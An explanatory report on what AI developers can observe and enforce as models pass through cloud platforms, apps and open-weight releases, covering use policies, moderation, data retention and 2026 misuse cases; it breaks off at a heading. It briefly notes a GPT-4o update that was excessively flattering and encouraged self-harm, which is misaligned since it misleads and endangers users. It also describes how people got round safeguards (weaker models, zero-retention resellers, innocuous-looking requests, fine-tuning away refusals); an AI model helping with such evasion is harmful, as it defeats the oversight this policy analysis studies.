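# What AI model developers can see and enforce along the supply chain, from their own services to open weights

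## What can the developer of an AI model see and enforce?

Foundation models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The organisation that trains a model, its developer, usually publishes a list of prohibited uses, such as fraud, harassment or making sexual images of children. Whether the developer can detect a breach and act on it depends largely on how the model reaches the person using it. People may use a model on the developer's own website, use it inside another company's product, rent it through a cloud provider, or download it and run it on their own machine.

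Suppose someone asks the developer's own chatbot to write an email that poses as a bank and asks customers for their passwords, which almost any such list would prohibit. The request goes to computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can see the text, the account that sent it and whatever that account sent before. The model may refuse, because the developer trained it to. If it doesn't, a filter (a separate program that scans prompts and answers) may still block the email, and the developer can close the account afterwards. But the developer may not be able to tell a fraudster from a security trainer preparing a staff exercise, because both can type the same request, and the chat doesn't show whether anyone sends the email.

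Suppose the developer has also published the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer doesn't see the request. The model is still trained to refuse, but the user can remove the refusal by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour. The user has no account for the developer to close. The developer may still know who obtained the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on AI-made sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults, reports that developers who publish weights often ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy before the download. The developer still cannot control what people do with the model once they have it.

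### The supply chain

Most real arrangements involve more parties than either of these. The AI supply chain is the network of organisations through which a model passes from developer to end user. Organisations nearer the developer are "upstream", and those nearer the user are "downstream". The organisations downstream of the developer include cloud platforms, which rent out models on their own computers, and deployers, which use a model in a product or service. They also include firms that fine-tune models for a trade or a language, and model hubs such as Hugging Face, which store and distribute models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) also counts chip makers, data suppliers and investors as part of the chain, but the part that matters for use rules runs from the developer to the end user.

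Cen and colleagues argue that the AI supply chain is a network rather than a line. One organisation can hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. The network also has loops, as when data from users flows back to improve the model they were using, and some links, such as partnerships, have no direction. The map that Cen and colleagues built from more than 13,000 public documents contains about 9,700 organisations, but it leaves out private deals. This gap matters here because private contracts often set the terms on which a cloud platform or a large customer lets a developer look at its traffic.

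The route through the supply chain can also change from one run to the next. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe a video service that calls a second company's recognition service only when it detects a face. That recognition service has suppliers of its own. A developer therefore cannot map the chain once and rely on that map to know where its model is being used. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see.

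### Four things to see, four things to do

A developer's visibility is what it can learn about who uses its model, for what purpose, in which setting and with what result. These are worth separating because a developer often knows one without the others.

An account or a payment card is weak evidence of a user's identity. Many customers reach models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues found that providers typically made few checks, if any, on who those customers were or what they intended. Practice has since changed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points to Anthropic's identity verification for Claude users as an example of screening.

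Content is the prompt and the answer. Setting is which product the request comes from, what sort of person is using it, and whether anybody checks the answer before acting on it. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller has a different meaning in a hospital pharmacy's software than in a companion app for teenagers, and the text alone may not show which product it came from. Outcome is what happens afterwards, which even a developer that runs everything itself mostly has to guess, or wait for a complaint to find out.

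So a model developer can learn from a download form who took the model, but not what they ask it. When someone builds an app on an API, every prompt passes through the model developer's computers, but the developer may not know who wrote it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that providers of closed models, whose weights are not published, can monitor usage, but that their view of actual downstream uses "remains narrow". The document is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights, so they have no obvious motive to favour either open or closed models.

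Enforcement ability is the developer's power to prevent, detect, punish or end a use that breaks its rules. Prevention stops a harmful answer from being produced or from reaching the user, through trained refusals, filters, or turning a customer away at sign-up. Detection means noticing a breach, at the time or later. It depends on the developer being able to see content, unlike prevention, since a refusal works even if nobody reads the log. Punishment penalises a person or a company, for instance by capping their queries, closing their account or suing them. Withdrawal ends the use by taking the model away from one customer or from everybody.

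Closed models and models with published weights differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own systems. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, whether or not its data and code are public. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working.

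Most of these powers depend on the developer controlling the interface between the user and the model. Tse and colleagues point out that this is true of checks on customers' identity, restrictions on an API's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model is in use. A developer that gives up the interface loses all three. Trained refusals are the main power that doesn't depend on the interface, and a legal claim against the user is another.

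### Where the rules are written

A developer lists the prohibited uses of its model in an acceptable use policy, which is legally binding and placed in terms of service or in a licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains that these policies usually prohibit users from generating certain types of content and from using the model in certain fields. They also entitle the developer to act against users who break these rules, for example by limiting their queries or banning their accounts.

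This differs from a model card, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its intended uses, limits and out-of-scope uses. A model card is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service do not generally refer to it. An out-of-scope use therefore goes against the developer's advice, but it breaks an agreement only if the licence or terms also prohibit it.

Besides acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, developers have what Klyman calls model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Developers apply these by training the model to be more likely to refuse certain prompts, or by filtering its answers. The two sets of rules only partly overlap. Many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude content. A model may also readily do something that the developer's acceptable use policy bans, because developers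 put less effort into training refusals for prohibitions that few of them share.

This distinction matters more the further a model travels. A trained refusal moves with the weights and works, until somebody strips it out, with no one watching. An acceptable use policy needs somebody to notice the breach and then somebody with the means to act on it. (Whether a court would uphold such a policy when it comes as a licence on published weights is also in doubt.)

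### What developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman's paper is also the fullest count of what these policies contained early in the industry's development. It describes April 2024, when the leading models in his sample were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, so it is now a historical record. He went through 30 developers' policies line by line to compile a list of 127 distinct restrictions, then went through them again to mark which policies contained each one. Misinformation or disinformation and harassment or abuse were the most common, with 26 policies each, while 21 policies explicitly named child harm or child sexual abuse material and only 7 named weapons. A policy that didn't name a use did not necessarily permit it, because all 30 also banned content that violates the law.

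Twelve of the 30 developers published the weights of their main model series. Their lists averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for the 18 closed developers, even though the closed developers are the ones who can enforce their lists.

Klyman offers three possible reasons. Open developers often reuse Responsible AI Licenses, which are standard licences that already contain many use restrictions. The sample may also be lopsided, because many open developers have no policy and are left out of the average, while the closed developers with policies include small companies without large legal teams. Finally, open developers often cannot enforce their policies against individual users, so adding a prohibition may have fewer drawbacks for them. For example, a developer that has only published the weights can ban medical advice without having to decide what to do about paying customers who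 ask for it, as a closed developer would.

The numbers give the last idea little support, because they barely establish a gap between open and closed developers. Counts ranged from 6 (the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates) to 44 (Meta and Stability AI) among open developers, and from 12 (Perplexity) to 69 (Anthropic) among closed ones. With Klyman's standard deviations of 13.5 and 15.1, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 5.3, which is larger than the difference itself. The open policies are also not independent of one another. Those of BigCode, BigScience and Databricks agree on more than 90% of the 127 categories, which fits the explanation from standard licences fairly well. The safer conclusion is that open developers prohibited roughly as much as closed ones did, and the length of a developer's list did not indicate its power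 to enforce it.

### Release options and channels

How much a developer can enforce is partly its own choice, made when it decides how to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven options, each with more access than the one before:

- a fully closed model, which outsiders cannot use at all (Google's Flamingo)
- hosted access through a particular application (Midjourney v7)
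- access through an API (Claude 4)
- an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model (GPT-5)
- weights available for download (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1)
- weights, data and code available for download, with restrictions on use (BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience)
- weights, data and code available with no restrictions on use

The important change in a developer's control comes between offering a fine-tuning API and letting people download the model. According to Zhang, a developer that keeps its model closed can still update its filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down, but it can do none of these once the model has been downloaded.

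That scale sorts models by what a user can access. It leaves out intermediaries between the user and the developer, which matter just as much for visibility. A request through the developer's own API and a request to the same model through a cloud platform both count as API access, though the developer may learn quite different things from each. The scale also has no step for a closed model that runs on a customer's premises. Klyman, for example, classed the German developer Aleph Alpha as closed while noting that it supplied weights to customers on their own premises.

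The table below is therefore organized by channel. Its last row covers derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise changing another model. The entries describe the developer's usual position, which a contract can improve or worsen.

| Channel | What the developer can see | What the developer can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Own app | Account, prompts and answers; some of the setting; outcomes rarely | Prevention, detection, punishment and withdrawal |
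| Direct API | Customer's account, prompts and answers; little of the setting | The same four, against the customer |
| Third-party app | App maker's account and the text it sends; usually not the end users | Filters on the text; sanctions on the app maker, and on end users only through it |
| Cloud platform | What the platform agrees to pass on | Trained refusals; contract terms; otherwise depends on the platform |
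| Customer's own network or device | Who the customer is; use only if the customer reports it | Trained refusals; contract terms; refusal of updates or renewal |
| Open weights | Download counts, perhaps contact details; no view of private use | Trained refusals until somebody removes them; licence claims; no recall |
| Derivative of open weights | Public listings, if the maker posts the model and names its origin | Licence claims, if any; requests to hubs to take copies down |

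The developer loses different information at different points in the supply chain. When customers reach the model through another company's app, the developer can see the text but not who the end users are. When a customer runs the model on its own network, the developer can't see the text, but it knows who the customer is and has a contract with it. Once the weights are public, the developer may not know who is running the model, and it may not recognise a derivative as its own.

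## Why does the developer see less with each step between it and the user?

An organisation in a supply chain normally knows whom it deals with directly, and may know whom those organisations deal with. Beyond that, it often can't find out where the data goes. Cobbe and colleagues place this accountability horizon one or two steps away, though the exact point varies with the organisation and the chain.

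The first step away from a model's developer is the customer that pays for the API, and the second is that customer's own customers. A firm might build a writing tool on the API and sell it to marketing agencies, which use it to write for their clients. The developer knows the firm and may know that it sells to agencies, but probably can't name the agencies' clients, one of which may want fake product reviews.

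Companies that deploy a model also lack information, because they typically have no access to the model itself and often don't know how its developer trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. A developer writing an acceptable use policy, for example, must decide what to prohibit before it knows most of the settings in which people will use the model.

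Part of this is the older "many hands" problem. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems raise a particular form of the problem, because groups build them, often with components from elsewhere. At that time a vendor usually assembled the components into one finished product. With cloud services, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, each organisation keeps running its own component and the others send data to it. So besides the difficulty of assigning responsibility, a developer may not know who the user is, and it can't demand an explanation from someone it can't identify.

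Cen and colleagues' dataset gives some idea of how far real chains extend. They began with 36 foundation model developers, searched for documents month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from them. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Some entries show the second step clearly. For example, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model. Counting only links in which one organisation supplies another, the dataset has 852 organisations two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 two steps downstream of Anthropic.

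Those two figures don't measure how many organisations use the developers' models, because a path from OpenAI to Google and on to one of Google's customers adds to the total even if that customer never uses an OpenAI model. The dataset also misses a lot. It relies mainly on English-language pages that Google Search returned for a user in San Francisco, and it is densest around the 36 developers that the search began with. About 80% of the links appear in only one document. The individual entries look fairly reliable, though. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status and they couldn't check the other four. The dataset is good evidence that chains extend beyond the second step, but it doesn't measure how much a developer knows about them.

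### Why information stops

The simplest reason is that data stays with whoever processes it. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. They describe a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. When an employee types that they feel overwhelmed, the system retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan, and a formal report goes on file, although the employee may only have had a stressful afternoon. If the company runs the open-weight model itself, the model's developer sees none of this. Even if the developer ran the model, it would receive the request with the crisis label already attached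 and couldn't tell whether the label was right.

The instructions to the model also come in layers. One layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) notes that app makers can add their own system prompts without seeing what others have added, and that end users see none of them. These hidden layers affect the answers. In tests of six commercial models with 50 demographic descriptors, the models consistently described groups with more bias when the demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Somebody who sees only the user's message and the answer may therefore be unable to explain the answer. A developer that runs the model receives all the layers, though it may not know why the app maker wrote them.

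Commercial secrecy is another reason. An app maker's customer list and its instructions to the model are valuable, and the developer may sell a competing product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks stays with separate members of the supply chain, "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality". This is a guess about motive, and it concerns warnings that should pass down to the organisation using a system, but the motive seems at least as strong for information passing up to the developer. Cobbe and colleagues observe that the largest AI providers operate across many markets and use their customers' data to improve their own technology. That gives a customer good reason to share as little as possible.

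Privacy law and related contracts can also discourage a developer from looking at how customers use its models. EU data protection law distinguishes a controller, which bears the main responsibility for how personal data is used, from a processor, which acts only on the controller's instructions. Companies that sell AI as a service typically claim in their agreements to be processors, which leaves most of the legal duties with the customer. But a processor that studies customers' prompts for its own purposes is probably acting as a controller, so a developer that wants to limit its legal duties has a reason not to study them.

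Providers partly create this barrier themselves, since they often write the contracts and offer them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The barrier may also be weaker than it looks. Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly given the facts more weight than the contract when deciding who is a controller. The court has also confirmed that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But a controller that doesn't know who the recipients are can name just the categories they fall into, so this right is also limited by how far the controller can see along the chain.

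Developers also see less when the supply chain changes from one use to the next. Neumann and Singh expect such changes to become more common with AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent may search for a suitable outside service during a task and pick one that its maker never considered. A log could record the choice, but only whoever holds the log could check it afterwards.

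Even where the links are stable, records of them are poor. Ordinary software has standard registries, such as PyPI for Python, and mature tools that find which programs depend on a faulty component. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of models on Hugging Face, found nothing comparable for language models. Information about a model's origins is scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers, and nobody enforces complete record-keeping. When somebody finds a flaw in a model, people who built on that model must read documentation to work out which of their own models or applications the flaw affects.

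Finally, people may not ask for information they could get. Widder and Nafus (2023) argue that modular work narrows what each party sees as its responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026), which cites their work, describes this happening both between organisations and inside them, where several teams share responsibility until no one person has to answer for a bad outcome. An engineer who adapts a model for a client may consider misuse the client's business, while the client may assume the original developer has dealt with it. Either could report a problem to the developer, but neither thinks it is their job to do so.

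A developer can act against several of these causes. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a major provider can usually dictate terms because it depends less on any one customer than the customer depends on it. It could use that power to demand more information. They suggest "know your customer" checks, which banks already use, and technical monitoring for misuse, but add that such measures reach only one or two steps along the chain.

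### What happens to information that firms do pass on

Information can also become less accurate as it passes from firm to firm. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with an imagined hiring tool. An employer has to explain to a rejected applicant why the tool gave a low score, but the tool relies on outside services, for instance to extract text from a CV. The tool's maker can't inspect those services, so it has to combine its suppliers' explanations with an explanation of its own model.

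An explanation here means an estimate of how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Suppliers make these estimates from a limited number of test queries, so each contains some error. The tool's maker combines them with the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects along the chain, and the errors pass through the same multiplication. For a straight chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error at the end is at most

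A^(d−1) × e + B × (1 + A + A² + … + A^(d−2)),

where e is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and A and B are constants that depend on how noisy the estimates are and how strongly the models respond to their inputs. If A were 2, a chain of five models would multiply the original error by up to 16, before adding the second term. The limit grows exponentially only if A is greater than 1. Below that, the original error fades and the total stays bounded however long the chain becomes.

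Hopkins and colleagues then simulated chains of different lengths and widths, where width is the number of suppliers that each model draws on. They used small neural networks and artificial data with 12 features, and ran 50 trials. For 100 inputs in each trial, they compared an explanation that combined the suppliers' accounts with one obtained by querying the whole system directly. As the chains became longer and wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions and the median error rose. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about their application to get a different result.

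The simulation used toy networks, so it can't show how large the loss would be in a real product. It also concerns information moving downstream, towards the applicant, while a developer enforcing use rules needs information about users to move upstream. Much of that information is never passed on, which is a different problem from gradual distortion. Hopkins and colleagues say their result is a reason for care with any information that passes along a chain, but their proof covers only this type of explanation. By analogy, the proof supports the wider point that a firm will inherit its neighbours' errors if it relies on their accounts and can't check them. A developer is in a similar position when it receives an abuse report from an app maker that got it from a reseller.

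### From a violation to a sanction

An invented example shows how these gaps combine. Before a developer can punish a violation or cut off the user, four things have to happen. The developer has to observe some trace of the violation, recognise it as a breach, and attribute it to a person or company that it can act against. Then the sanction has to hold, since a ban achieves little if the user opens a new account the next day. The chance of an effective sanction is

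P(observed) × P(recognised) × P(attributed) × P(sanction holds),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. None of the figures in the table are measurements.

| Route to the user | Observed | Recognised | Attributed | Sanction holds | Effective sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Another company's app | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | about 5% |
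| Copy on the user's own machine | near 0 | any value | any value | any value | near 0 |

On its own service, the developer receives all the text, but in this example it misjudges half of the violations because the text is ambiguous. When people use another company's app, the developer still receives most of the text but has less context for judging it, and many people's requests arrive under the app maker's single account.

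The chance of a sanction falls by a factor of about 5.6 between the first two rows, and very little of that drop comes from the developer seeing less text. Weaker attribution alone cuts the chance to a third. If the app maker attached a stable code to each end user's requests, and this raised attribution back to 0.9, the chance of a sanction would rise to about 15%, even if the developer read no more prompts than it does now.

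Stricter rules would barely change the chance of a sanction when the user runs a copy on their own machine. That chance is the product of several probabilities, so it can't be larger than the smallest of them. If the developer learns of one violation in a thousand, perhaps because the user posts the result online, the chance of a sanction is at most 0.1%. Stricter rules mainly raise the later probabilities, such as the chance of recognizing a violation. Clearer wording might raise that from 0.5 to 0.6, which on the developer's own service would lift the chance of a sanction from 27% to 32%.

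The percentages apply to a single violation, and heavy users take that risk many times. If attempts were independent, someone who broke the rules ten times would have a 96% chance of an effective sanction on the developer's own service and a 39% chance through the app. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that misses one fraudulent email will probably miss the next one like it. The calculation also leaves out violations that a refusal or a filter prevents.

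### When distance is a poor guide

How much a developer can see depends on who runs the model and who holds the logs of its use. Visibility often falls with each organisation between the developer and the user, but the number of steps is only a rough indicator.

A developer can see more of how an open-weight model is used than a closed one, depending on where each model runs. When someone uses an open-weight model on its developer's own website, the prompts reach the developer's computers just as they would with a closed model. A closed model inside a sealed military network may send nothing back, even if the developer deals with the customer directly. Publishing weights makes the model itself easier for outsiders to examine, but as Neumann and Singh point out, the software and infrastructure around it can stay hidden.

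Someone else may have records of what the developer can't see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes paying more attention to organisations that host models, since they can count downloads if they distribute a model, and queries or users if they run it. A company that rents out an open-weight model on its own servers can therefore keep records that the model's developer lacks, and the developer could negotiate for them or a regulator could require them. A person running the same model on a laptop may leave no record with anyone else.

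Public disclosures don't show how much developers know. The California report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Developers scored lowest on downstream impact, averaging 15%. A low score could mean that they lacked the information or that they chose not to publish it.

An intermediary can even add information. The developer learns more about the setting when a question about a lethal dose comes through a hospital pharmacy's software than when it comes through a general chatbot, though the developer may no longer be able to see who is asking.

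Even on its own chatbot, with no intermediary, the developer can't see why a user wants something or what they do with it. It can't tell whether a fake bank email is meant for fraud or for security training, or see whether anyone sends it.

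## What can a developer do when it runs the model itself?

When people use a developer's own app or its direct API, the developer controls the whole path between the request and the answer. Its controls work fairly well against some kinds of misuse and badly against others.

### From sign-up to sanction

The developer can begin by limiting who gets an account. It may refuse customers from certain countries, require a payment card, or ask some or all customers for proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the company's systems can require verification when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

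Once an account is open, software does most of the checking, because there is too much text for people to read. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (programs that sort content into categories, such as allowed and prohibited), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It rarely flags the wrong file, but it misses new images. A classifier can catch new material but raises more false alarms. Either tool can block content at once or flag it for a later check.

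A developer can't simply ban everyone a classifier flags, because when violations are rare, most flags can be wrong. In a hypothetical example, 1 in 100,000 requests breaks a rule, so 100 million requests contain 1,000 violations. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. A slower, more careful model can discard many of the false alarms. Human reviewers can then look at the account's history, which is often more informative than a single request.

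If the reviewers confirm a breach, the developer can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic's investigators also look for other accounts the same people hold. When they call a weapons project "disrupted", they mean they banned every account they could link to the project.

The developer may also tell the authorities. US law requires online providers that find sexual abuse imagery of children to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. For most other misuse, the developer largely decides for itself whether to report it. Anthropic shared findings from many of its cases with governments and other AI companies.

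### What the developer keeps and what it deletes

A developer needs records to investigate a customer. In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's consumer terms in late 2025 set a retention period of 30 days for most chats, five years if the user allowed training on them, and up to two years for chats that its safety systems had flagged. Under rules like these, unflagged text is usually deleted first, including violations that the classifiers missed. A developer that becomes suspicious of a customer in June may be unable to read what that customer asked in March.

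Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and answers once the model has responded. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. Filters can still block a request, because they run while the developer's computers are processing the text. But the developer can't review past requests, so it may miss one that seems innocent alone but would look suspicious beside fifty others from the same account. It still knows who the customer is and how much they use the model, so it can end the contract, though with less evidence for doing so.

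A developer may also want to know how people generally use its model without having staff read private chats. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and a description for each group. The system drops groups that are too small, because they might reveal something about a particular person. An analyst can learn that many people want help with job applications without seeing anybody's CV. Anthropic later used the same method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work.

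Clio is better at finding patterns than at finding rare events. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. A lone scientist with a dangerous project would be much harder to spot, because their chats might fall into a group too small to keep or into a large, innocent one such as "help with grant applications". To ban anybody, staff must be able to trace a group back to its accounts, which gives up some of the privacy the method was meant to protect.

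### Fine-tuning on the developer's computers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the resulting model for that customer. The developer can scan the examples, test the new model before the customer uses it, filter its answers and delete it.

These checks matter because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. The developer therefore needs to test the finished model as well as scan the training examples for prohibited content, and to keep a separate filter that the customer's training can't change.

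### Bans, reports and cases

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*, a page of enforcement figures. It had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. Misuse almost certainly didn't grow eightfold in that time. The total includes accounts banned for breaching the terms of service or regional restrictions as well as for prohibited uses, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. Its September report describes several networks with thousands of fraudulent accounts each, so bulk account creation may explain much of the rise.

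Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Some people banned by mistake won't appeal, so the 0.4% doesn't measure the error rate.

Child-safety reports are easier to interpret because they concern one kind of content. Anthropic sent 15,079 of them to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash-matching, which detects already known files, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same six months, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. These figures can't show which company's users behave worse, because the two services differ in size and features and, as OpenAI explains, several reports may concern the same user or image.

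For other misuse, OpenAI mainly publishes case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that it disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Some of its investigations began outside its own systems. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how OpenAI used a lead from WhatsApp to find a Cambodian group that ran romance and investment scams. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank. Google's threat researchers also drew on outside knowledge for a January 2025 report, which examined how government-backed hacking groups they already tracked were using Gemini, Google's model.

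A developer can sometimes learn about outcomes too, if users write about them. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts whose operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had reacted to the news, so OpenAI could connect activity in its logs with effects in Peru and Europe.

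But the operators were also exaggerating. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, and that OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims. OpenAI had the operators' own reports but still had to check them against outside evidence. It didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned.

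### The biological research cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company believes no other firm had publicly shared such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, described the users as working scientists, and didn't claim they intended harm. The research was dual-use, meaning it could help produce a medicine or a weapon.

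The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants were interested in how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system, and planned to work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but the combination of this research and the military setting worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

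Anthropic's investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of its requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents. Since the platform could also use a competitor's model, a refusal from Claude didn't necessarily end a scientist's project.

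In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is some evidence that the safeguards on the stronger models reduced the harm, but the weaker models still helped with a project that Anthropic considers dangerous.

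The third case involved a much more capable model. More than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through one account in a few days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers didn't block the work because the applicant proposed to weaken the virus. But someone who knows which genes make a virus dangerous could also try to preserve or strengthen them.

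The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms and software to optimise them, aiming to develop painkillers and other drugs. The catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

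Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't need to decide whether the research was legitimate. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept the account.

These five cases were among about 35 research efforts that Anthropic found when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most of the 35 or so efforts were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

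Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in advanced biology. It wants developers to reserve the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users and to keep enough data to notice misuse. The last three cases support the claim about classifiers fairly well, because the text alone didn't settle whether the work was safe. The conclusion also suits a company that sells access to closed models, and outsiders can't check the cases while the names and transcripts stay secret. But Anthropic admitted unflattering facts, such as the operator's return within days, which makes its account more believable.

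Controlling the hosting made these discoveries possible, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out.

### Where enforcement falls short

A ban cuts off a user's access to the model, but the user keeps anything already made with it. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, built a phone surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design without stopping the surveillance. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had likewise built simulation tools that work offline.

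Banned users also come back or switch to other models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a Russian influence operation had returned. OpenAI also said it was disrupting more and more people who used several companies' models. Each company then sees only part of what these people are doing. Sharing information helps, but only after one company has noticed something.

Safeguards are weakest when no single request reveals the purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the requests looked harmless. In another case, an employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. Each step was a price enquiry, a supplier search or a tender document, all routine work for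 an honest purchasing department.

A developer can read a conversation with its model and still not know how the model is being used. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fictional people on a network of dating apps, and they exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its standing instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. To recognize the deception, Anthropic also needed to know what the app had promised its customers.

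### Misuse that nobody detects

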